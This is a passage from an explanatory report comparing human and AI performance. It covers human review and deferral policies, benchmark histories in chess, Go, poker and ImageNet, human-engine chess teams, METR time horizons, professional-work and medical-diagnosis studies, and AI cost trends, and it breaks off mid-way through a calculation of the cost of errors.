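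If the person and the machine tend to err in the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence. A guaranteed gain then requires a more accurate machine or a less accurate person, in proportion to how closely their errors match. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation, since the person would be relying on the machine mainly because of their own weakness. In their data on real forecasts, people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this similarity but didn't reliably remove it.

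A guaranteed gain is a strict standard. Someone willing to accept a small risk of doing worse in return for a likely improvement could use the machine in many more cases. The result does show that being rational isn't enough to make a person useful next to a machine, because they also need evidence about where it fails.

### Sending only some cases to a person

This all assumes that the person takes part in every decision. An organisation can instead leave most cases to the machine and send the rest to a person, an approach that computer scientists call learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. One predicts the answer, and the other, a "rejector", determines whether that prediction is used or the case goes to the expert.

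The review rule shows why this can work. Suppose the 95% machine is 99% accurate on nine-tenths of cases and 59% accurate on the rest, and its confidence scores show which cases are which. The same reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers, would lower accuracy on the easy cases from 99% to 96.4% and raise it on the hard ones from 59% to about 74%. Reviewing every case gives an overall accuracy of 94.2%, as before, but reviewing only the hard tenth gives about 96.5%.

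Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this idea into a procedure, which they tried on a fact-checking task:

1. Adjust the machine's probabilities so that they can be taken literally. Of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true, 70% should be true.
2. Show these probabilities to people and measure how often they then classify statements correctly, separately for each probability.
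3. Compare this with the machine's own accuracy. For a statement it rates 70% or 30% likely to be true, the machine is right 70% of the time.
4. Send a case to a person only where people do better.

In step 3, participants did worse than the machine when it was confident, which perfectly rational people would never do, since they could copy it. The main reason was that participants were too sure of their own information. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the machine was confident and send people the uncertain ones. Showing people the machine's assessment of those uncertain cases made almost no further difference.

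The procedure can also predict how a better machine would change the person's role, assuming people respond to its probabilities as they did before. With GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, the best policy sends 45.5% of statements to people and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate than full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, the best policy sends 13.9% to people and is 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. Sending statements to people therefore avoids roughly one error for every 35 they check with the newer model, compared with one for every 20 with the older model.

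If people instead decided every case with GPT-5.6 Sol's help, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the model alone. Mistakes in the answer key probably affect both figures. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The participants were also amateurs, so expert fact-checkers might keep a larger role.

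Selective deferral does not catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence, because no person sees them. In the example above, it misses 90 such errors in every 10,000 cases.

Sending cases to people also works only if they would correct more of the machine's errors in those cases than they would introduce. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sets out this condition formally. A machine's low confidence doesn't prove that a person would do better, because the case may be hard for people too. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the general point that the person's and the machine's predictions alone can't show which of them is better at which cases. To find out, an organisation needs records of both sets of predictions and the actual outcomes.

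Collecting those records takes some of the human time the policy is supposed to save. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm for an organisation that has a fixed budget for checking and doesn't know how reliable its AI is on each task. The algorithm learns from early checks where further ones are most needed. People may also contribute less than expected on the cases they receive. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the AI's suggestions on uncertain cases adopted 61% of the wrong ones.

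### Delay

Even a check that improves accuracy takes time. Suppose a piece of work takes an expert 60 minutes and a colleague then spends 5 minutes checking it, for a total of 65 minutes. A machine that works 100 times faster finishes in 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, but the check still takes 5 minutes. The whole process is therefore only

65 / (0.6 + 5) ≈ 11.6

times faster. Making the machine 1,000 times faster than the expert raises this to 12.8. With an instantaneous machine it would be 65 / 5, or 13, so the speed-up can never exceed that.

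This is Amdahl's law again, and the gain is even smaller when the machine takes over less of the process. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design in which producing a candidate design takes 20% of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235.

These calculations assume that each step starts only after the previous one finishes. *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges that real projects often overlap steps, for instance by checking one part while the machine produces the next. A team can also use a faster machine to do more work rather than to finish the same work sooner, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses.

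But if a person must check everything, more output means more checking. The machine in the example produces 100 pieces an hour, while one reviewer can check 12. Keeping up would take more than eight reviewers, and each piece would still take at least 5.6 minutes to produce and check. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a report on AI agents that design computer chips, calls human review the major bottleneck. The only remedy its developers have found is for the human designers to think through the main constraints before the agents start.

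Checking a machine's answers can stop being worth the time well before it starts to lower accuracy. If a reviewer fixes 40% of the machine's errors but spoils 3% of its correct answers, and each check takes five minutes, the reviewer spends about 89 minutes per net error removed when the machine is 80% accurate. At 92% accuracy, which is still below the point where checking lowers accuracy, that rises to almost 19 hours.

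Selective deferral also reduces the delay. If only one piece in ten goes to a reviewer, the average time falls to 1.1 minutes, about 59 times faster than the original 65 minutes. The pieces a person checks still take 5.6 minutes each, so selective deferral doesn't help when those are the urgent ones.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies systems that act without review, which are the only option when consulting a person before each action is impossible or too slow. The person still chooses when to hand over control, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does. To choose well, the driver has to recognise in advance which situations the car handles better.

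## Long records from games, image recognition and weather forecasting

Chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player, and they have kept improving at about the same pace since. For years after they passed the best players, a person working with a program could still sometimes beat programs playing alone. That advantage has disappeared or become too small to measure.

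### How long machines took

To measure these crossings, the research group AI Impacts counts the time from when a machine first matched a human beginner to when one first surpassed the best human.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures playing strength by Elo rating. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. The crossing starts in 1957, when a program apparently played at about 800, but this is shaky because it comes from a diagram for which the roboticist Hans Moravec gave no source. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. AI Impacts did not choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger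 overall.

The dates for Go are rougher still. Early programs had no ratings because they rarely entered human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but they played only three games. Grace finds better evidence in a new version from October 2017, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The October version was stronger than Ke Jie unless he would have won about nine in ten games against the May version.

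ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In the standard test, a person or program picks five of 1,000 categories for each picture and is marked correct if any of them matches the label. Few people do this as a hobby, so AI Impacts recruited five beginners, some of them friends of the researchers, for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Their median error rate was 19%. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1%. A neural network called AlexNet beat the beginners in 2012, with 15.3% errors, and a Microsoft network beat the better annotator in 2015, with 4.5%.

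In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Ellis adds a series for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It starts in 1997 with Loki, a University of Alberta program that played better than the average person, and ends in 2015 with Cepheus, which no opponent can expect to beat in the long run. Poker is a useful addition because players can't see each other's cards, whereas in chess and Go everything is on the board. AI Impacts (2020) also gives times for draughts and for the video game StarCraft.

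| Task | Starting level | End level | Dates | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | | About 20 |
| Limit hold 'em | Above average | Unbeatable | 1997–2015 | 18 |
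| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

### Why 49 years in one case and 3 in another

Much of the difference comes from who the AI systems were compared with. The best chess player in the world has spent a lifetime on the game and is better than millions of other players, while the best ImageNet annotator had practiced on a few hundred images and was the better of two people. If chess programs had only needed to beat someone who had played a few hundred games, they would have done so decades before 2006.

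The length of the crossing also depends on who counts as a "beginner". Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. At that average pace, the crossing would have taken about 33 years starting from an average player's level, and about 16 starting from a professional's. On ImageNet, the weakest of the five volunteers had an error rate of 26%, about the same as the winner of the 2011 contest. If AI Impacts had used that person as its beginner, the crossing would have taken four years. The best volunteer had an error rate of 11%, which AlexNet did not match in 2012, so with that person as the beginner, the crossing would have taken less than three years.

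For the same ImageNet record, Ellis counts the annotator as average, someone who makes twice as many errors as a beginner, and half as many errors as superhuman. On this scale, programs reached beginner level in 2013, average in 2015 and superhuman in 2017. Ellis therefore rates Microsoft's 2015 results as average, while AI Impacts rates them as superhuman, although both compare them with the same person.

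The poker series has a similar problem with its start and end points. Loki played against several opponents at once and Cepheus plays against one, so they were not playing quite the same game. "Unbeatable" is also a much stricter standard than "better than the best human". Polaris, an earlier Alberta program from 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals but later beat a team of six. If that win marks the point when programs surpassed the best humans, it took roughly ten years instead of 18.

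If we count from the first serious program instead, chess still takes 49 years, and so does Go, whose first program dates from 1968. Image recognition takes at least 17 years, counting from LeNet, a 1998 neural network. The gap between chess and ImageNet shrinks from about sixteenfold to threefold, because most of the slow work on image recognition came before programs reached the human range.

The machines also improved at different speeds. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that a chess program gains only about 30 to 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles in power. If hardware had been the only source of progress, gaining 2,100 points would have needed 35 to 70 doublings, or several decades even at one doubling a year. Image recognition had a more sudden boost. The ImageNet collection appeared in 2009, and graphics chips soon became fast enough to train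 much deeper networks on it.

Grace used the games record to argue that more general AI would probably also take some time to get from the ability of a low-paid worker to that of an AI researcher. But Grace also noted in the same essay that board games might all be exceptions of the same kind. In addition, a rough calculation from brain sizes suggested that doubling a human brain would add something like 300 rating points, so a machine that worked more like a brain might cross the range of human ability far faster than a chess program. Grace acknowledged that this estimate rests on several weak correlations. The durations in the table vary from 3 to 49 years, so they give little reason to expect any particular duration for a new task.

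### After the crossing

The same records are much better evidence on whether machines stop improving at the human level. By July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558, according to AI Impacts, which is 656 points more than Rybka had in 2006. That is a gain of about 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year while programs were still catching up with people. On these figures, programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the best human.

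The Elo formula converts a difference in rating into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in rating. It is 676 between the 2020 program and Carlsen at his peak, so the program should score about 98%. The true figure could differ, because programs are rated mainly on games against other programs, while people are rated on games against people. But a small error in matching the two scales would still leave the program far ahead.

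Progress in limit hold 'em stopped above the human level, once a program played so well that nobody could gain an edge over it and there was almost nothing left to improve. Researchers then moved on to harder versions of poker. In no-limit hold 'em, where players choose the size of their bets, a Carnegie Mellon program roughly tied with professionals in 2015, and its successor beat four of them by a wide margin in 2017. In 2019, another program beat professionals at tables of six (Ellis describes all three).

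On ImageNet, programs improved quickly up to 2015 and more slowly over the next five years. Progress slowed partly because errors were approaching zero and partly because the labels were becoming less useful for measuring improvement.

### Why ImageNet is weak evidence of superhuman vision

The human score on ImageNet comes from one person who labeled 1,500 images. With a sample that small, the annotator's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's first network to beat the human score, in February 2015, had an error rate of 4.94%. That is within the range, as is the 4.5% that AI Impacts used, so neither figure shows a clear lead over even this one annotator. Microsoft's best result that December, 3.6%, is below the range and does show a clear lead.

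According to the Microsoft researchers, whose analysis Ellis summarises, people mostly failed this test because they confused very similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or did not know that a category existed. These errors have little to do with eyesight. A network trained on all 1,000 categories always has every one available. Its errors tended to come in pictures where the right answer depended on context.

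A more basic difficulty is that people chose the labels that count as correct answers. Researchers have found that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which is higher than the error rate of the best programs. A program can still score above 94% because it gets five guesses, which may include both the right answer and the wrong label. It may also have learned the labellers' habits. A person who identified every picture correctly but gave only one answer would be marked wrong on every mislabelled picture.

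A 2016 image-recognition program had an error rate of 3.3%. When its developers reviewed the errors, they found that only 43% were failures to recognise the picture or involved pictures that a person would also find hard. In the rest, the label was wrong, named something less prominent in the picture, or meant nearly the same as the program's answer, such as "desktop computer" instead of "monitor". The program was therefore at fault on about 1.4% of the images, and any further gain in its score would have come largely from matching the labellers' choices.

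A reader who commented on Ellis's essay correctly concluded that a perfect ImageNet score would mean perfect agreement with human judgement. Like the panel's verdict on the Xinjiang scans, that standard can't show that a machine is more accurate than the people who set it. ImageNet does show that software can match careful human labelling in a tiny fraction of the time, which may be enough for sorting millions of photographs.

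### The tasks that leave long records

Chess, Go and poker have rules that settle who won, which makes self-play possible. ImageNet had a fixed answer key and a very large set of labelled pictures. Researchers could easily score every new program and compare it with last year's. These conditions produced the long records and also made rapid improvement easier, so the tasks in the table are a favourable sample. They can't show whether machines will surpass people at work with no agreed score, or how long that would take.

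Ellis had this problem with two other tasks. For robots handling objects, Ellis could not date even beginner-level performance. For computer-generated pictures, Ellis dates superhuman performance to 2021 but acknowledges that comparing people and AI at art is difficult, partly because a person always helped make the result. Most jobs include a lot of work that, like art, two competent people would score differently.

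### People and chess engines together

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He called it Advanced Chess and played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game, and the match ended 3–3. Because both players used computers, the match could not show whether a person with a computer was better than a computer alone.

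The freestyle tournaments that began on the internet in 2005 were a better test. Anybody could enter, in any combination of people and computers, including a chess program (an "engine") with no human help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with modest ratings of 1685 and 1398 won that year's event, using three computers to beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Their own chess was far too weak to explain the win, so their skill evidently lay in using the engines. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only quarter-finalist playing without human help lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

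The balance soon became less clear. Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running alone on 32 processors came first in the qualifying round of the sixth event, and that only a few experienced human players got through. Hardware may explain part of that result, since few teams had 32 processors.

The most systematic comparison, Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, looks at the quality of moves instead of results. It covers 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and almost as many by engines playing alone in those years, and uses a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate every move. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as the 2013 engine, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the engines playing alone.

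The two measures disagree, and both have flaws. A team that compares the suggestions of several engines may match the judging engine more often without playing better. The engines with the smallest errors had more thinking time in their matches than the freestyle players had. Regan's figures are consistent with either a modest advantage for the teams around 2005 to 2008 or no advantage.

Six years after those events, a human-machine team could still win. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament in which 30 invited players could use any programs and hardware they liked. A team called Intagrand finished first with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of the runner-up (*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, The Week in Chess, 2014). But the standings partly reflect carelessness. Molina, who took part, wrote in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014)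 that some players missed games or left an engine to play alone, and that the top places went to those who beat the weakest entrants most reliably. A person who avoids such mistakes is useful for being careful, not for understanding chess.

### Did engines overtake the pairs in 2017?

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish showed that chess engines had improved, but it could not show what a person would have added to either side, because no human-machine team took part. The economics blog Marginal Revolution nevertheless cited the match in *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (December 2017; "centaur" is the usual name for a human-machine team) as evidence that a person now added "absolutely nothing" to a chess team. People often date the end of the human contribution to chess to about 2017.

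In the same year, an engine won a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-machine team came third. This is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single tournament, and three years earlier a human-machine team had finished ahead of the engines in a similar one.

Gwern reached a similar verdict in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*. He estimated that human-computer pairs were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go, after which the person was a liability. He gave no data for either figure. He argued that a Go champion might have spotted an occasional error by the 2016 version of AlphaGo, but that the 2017 versions were too far ahead. This is plausible, though apparently nobody tested it.

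A commenter objected that one can't generalise to all human work from games with full information and a limited set of moves. Gwern replied that the economist Tyler Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when pairs of humans and engines were winning, and had encouraged complacency about jobs. Both are right, since chess has never been good evidence of whether people will always have a place beside machines. An engine has all the information about the board that its human partner has, so under the theory of overlap, chess is close to the worst case for the human.

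### Correspondence chess

The best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines, so every serious player works with one. If both players can simply play the engine's choice, a win means either that the winner improved on it or that the loser chose something worse.

Some correspondence chess players improved on their engines' play until fairly recently. Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game, the engines of the day recommended a line that kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that it led to an endgame in which the defender could block everything and draw. He found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, but the win was too many moves away for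 the engines to find. In another game, from 2017, he prepared a surprising move before play began and used a computer to confirm it.

According to Edwards, this became much harder with the arrival of engines based on neural networks. In his championship final, from 2020 to 2022, he finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner, the champion of the 1960s, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. In one drawn game of the final, Edwards spent 37 moves luring a single pawn forward as part of a long plan. He believed he could finish the plan, but it would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

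In the next final, no player won a game by such means. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws, and that the other ten had a winner only because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, whereas each of the first 30 finals had produced a single champion. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments. In November 2025, organisers began testing a scoring system that gives extra credit to a player who ends a drawn game with more material.

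These draws are strong evidence that people can no longer get measurably better results by trying to improve on the engine's moves, but they don't show that people make the engine play worse. A careful player with days to think can test any idea on the engine before playing it, so they will rarely replace a good move with a bad one. No unaided engine entered these finals, so nobody knows whether one would have scored the same. Both sides may now play well enough to draw every time, in which case a good contribution and a useless one would lead to the same result.

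The human advantage therefore ended at different times in different forms of chess. In fast freestyle play it had probably gone by 2017, though the evidence is thin. In slow correspondence play people remained useful until about 2020, some 14 years after engines passed the best human rating. One of their last jobs was to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed. By February 2024 a program was making that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

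### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting, like chess, has a clear score and decades of data, but it is a harder test because the outcome is uncertain and lives depend on it. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters look at the output of many computer models and then decide for themselves where a storm will go and how strong it will be. The official forecast therefore combines human judgment with model output, and the storm's actual path and strength later show whether the forecasters improved on the best model.

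That comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the best model is easier to pick after the storms than before them, and one season contains few storms. Forecasters also have a reason not to follow every shift in a model's output, since a forecast that swings back and forth is hard for the public to act on.

Forecasters also decide which warnings to issue with a forecast. Even if a model predicted every storm's track better than they do, its predictions alone would not determine where to issue a warning, because needless warnings and missing ones cause very different harms.

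### Ellis's predictions

Ellis used the records to predict which tasks AI would take over and which it would only help with.

| Task | Machine's level at the time, according to Ellis | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poker | Superhuman | Both |
| Image classification | Usually superhuman | Replace people |
| Summarising text | Average human, unreliable | Replace people |
| Still pictures | Superhuman, with human input | Help people |
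| Handling objects | Below human, with exceptions | Both |

Ellis's most confident prediction was about image classification, and it has proved partly right. Ellis expected AI to take over the work except for making training data, and listed medical imaging among the uses. Software now sorts ordinary photographs on a scale no human staff could manage. In radiology, however, British rules still require a person to sign each report, and the evidence on breast screening supports using software as a second reader but not yet as a replacement. A low error rate on ImageNet was a poor guide to radiology, where the images are different, mistakes are much more serious and someone must take legal responsibility.

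Ellis predicted that software would replace people at summarising, even though it was then unreliable. One 2019 study had found factual inconsistencies in 8% to 30% of summaries. Ellis expected the errors to shrink, and the long records support predictions of improvement like this one better than they support predictions of a date. There is no long series of scores for checking the predictions about pictures and physical work.

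Ellis expected AI to advise people on strategic decisions comparable to those in poker before it made any of them alone. Real decisions in business or politics are harder to model than a card game, and people may be reluctant to hand them over. People still compete at poker and chess because the point is to find out which person plays better, which is why over-the-board chess tournaments forbid electronic help. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero, and observers saw its style in his games, so the best human players may now be stronger because of the machines that beat them.

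## Tests of current systems for speed, cost and accuracy

No single scale, like a chess rating, covers general-purpose AI models, which can attempt thousands of different tasks. Researchers compare these models with people by how long a task takes an expert, whether other experts prefer the result, or whether the answer is right. On many such tests in 2025 and 2026, the best models matched or beat the people they were compared with, usually in less time and for less money. They did worse on work that had no clear score.

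### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The average of the successful times (a geometric mean) is the task's length.
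2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps by itself, attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off where it crosses 50%.

The curve is roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.87)

where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the horizon. The exponent comes from the average slope for METR's original tasks, as given in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, and it differs somewhat between models.

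METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI works for two hours.

The table's figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal attributes that figure to the news site The Information.

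| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. METR needed the update because its older tasks had become too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

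The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, the true value of a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be as low as about 17 hours or as high as 92.

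The difficulty of tasks for AI also rises unevenly with the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in the time people need.

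Critics such as Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, object that a 50% success rate is no measure of reliability. On the curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since METR would need many more short tasks to measure it. But an employer who can't tolerate more than one failure in a hundred should plan around tasks closer to 12 minutes than to 40 hours.

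Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In early 2025, METR estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. The distance or time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning tasks doubled every 2 to 6 months.

### Professional work

A program can check the answers to METR's main tasks. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, which tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set the tasks and completed them. Others in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.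 By December, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

OpenAI also estimated that models did these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. That estimate counts only the model's running time and fees, not the time people spend giving instructions, checking the result and fixing it. Each task also came with complete instructions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client wants before writing anything. OpenAI appears to have developed a second version of the benchmark for internal use. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists it among the benchmarks in the launch of GPT-6.2.

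Agents score lower in tests on a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

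With a 40-hour horizon, METR's curve predicts about 90% success on a three-hour task, almost twice OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap may come from differences in the human times, because METR's professionals are new to each project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. If a task that takes a researcher three hours would take a newcomer 30 hours, the curve predicts about 56% success, much closer to OpenAI's figure.

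Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap between results on tests and on real work. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A tenfold difference in human speed would still leave a gap of three or four times. Agents evidently fail at many short pieces of real work for reasons that have little to do with length.

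METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's own staff judged one of them, but the results fit the pattern in OpenAI's data.

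### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system, published in Science in October 2026, found one of the largest leads over professionals. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through the same cases and could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

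| Cases | Number | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| More typical emergency cases | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system's tests also cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

The system's lead depends on which physicians it is compared with and what resources they can use. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, 21 generalists diagnosed 19.9% of the journal's cases, while MAI-DxO diagnosed 85%. Those doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the 2026 study, physicians with reference materials scored 36.1%, which cut the system's lead from about 65 percentage points to 47. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, but UA.News' *Microsoft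 system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that Microsoft did not include them. The study therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone, but not that it beats the best available doctors.

The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary medicine, and the lead there was still 33.5 points. But the hospital admitted all 325 patients, so the test can't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in somebody who should go home.

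Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. With a short prompt and without Microsoft's panel, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases, at an estimated $8,400 a case for the diagnostic workup. The panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 a case. It made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more on the hard cases, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

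Another study in Science, published in April 2026, had reached a similar result. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases that included records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained the symptoms.

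Neither result shows how well doctors would do using such a system. Microsoft plans to study its system at Beth Israel Deaconess with patients who agree to take part. These patients will receive their usual care, and researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### The price of a given result

The price of matching an older model's performance falls quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index (2025), the price of a model that could equal GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a drop of about 280-fold, or roughly nineteenfold a year.

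Other measures give quite different rates. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT used some of Epoch AI's data and estimated a slower fall of about five- to tenfold a year. All of these rates are much faster than any plausible fall in the cost of an hour of skilled human work.

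Total spending on AI has not fallen with the price of each answer, because people ask for more answers. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day, and at these rates the AI costs more than employing many of the people who use it.

METR has also tried to find the budget at which a person becomes better value than an AI model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested this "expenditure horizon" on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each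 to improve on the contest's record from March 2026.

The AI was cheaper than people only for budgets below a limit of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have since come out. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can be cheaper for easy gains but more expensive for hard gains on the same task.

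### What an error costs

A low price per answer can hide a high cost per mistake. Suppose a machine costs $0.50 a case and is right 80% of the time, while a person costs $15 and is right 95% of the time. If each error costs L dollars, the average total cost of a case is

machine: 0.50 + 0.20L

person: 15 + 0.05L

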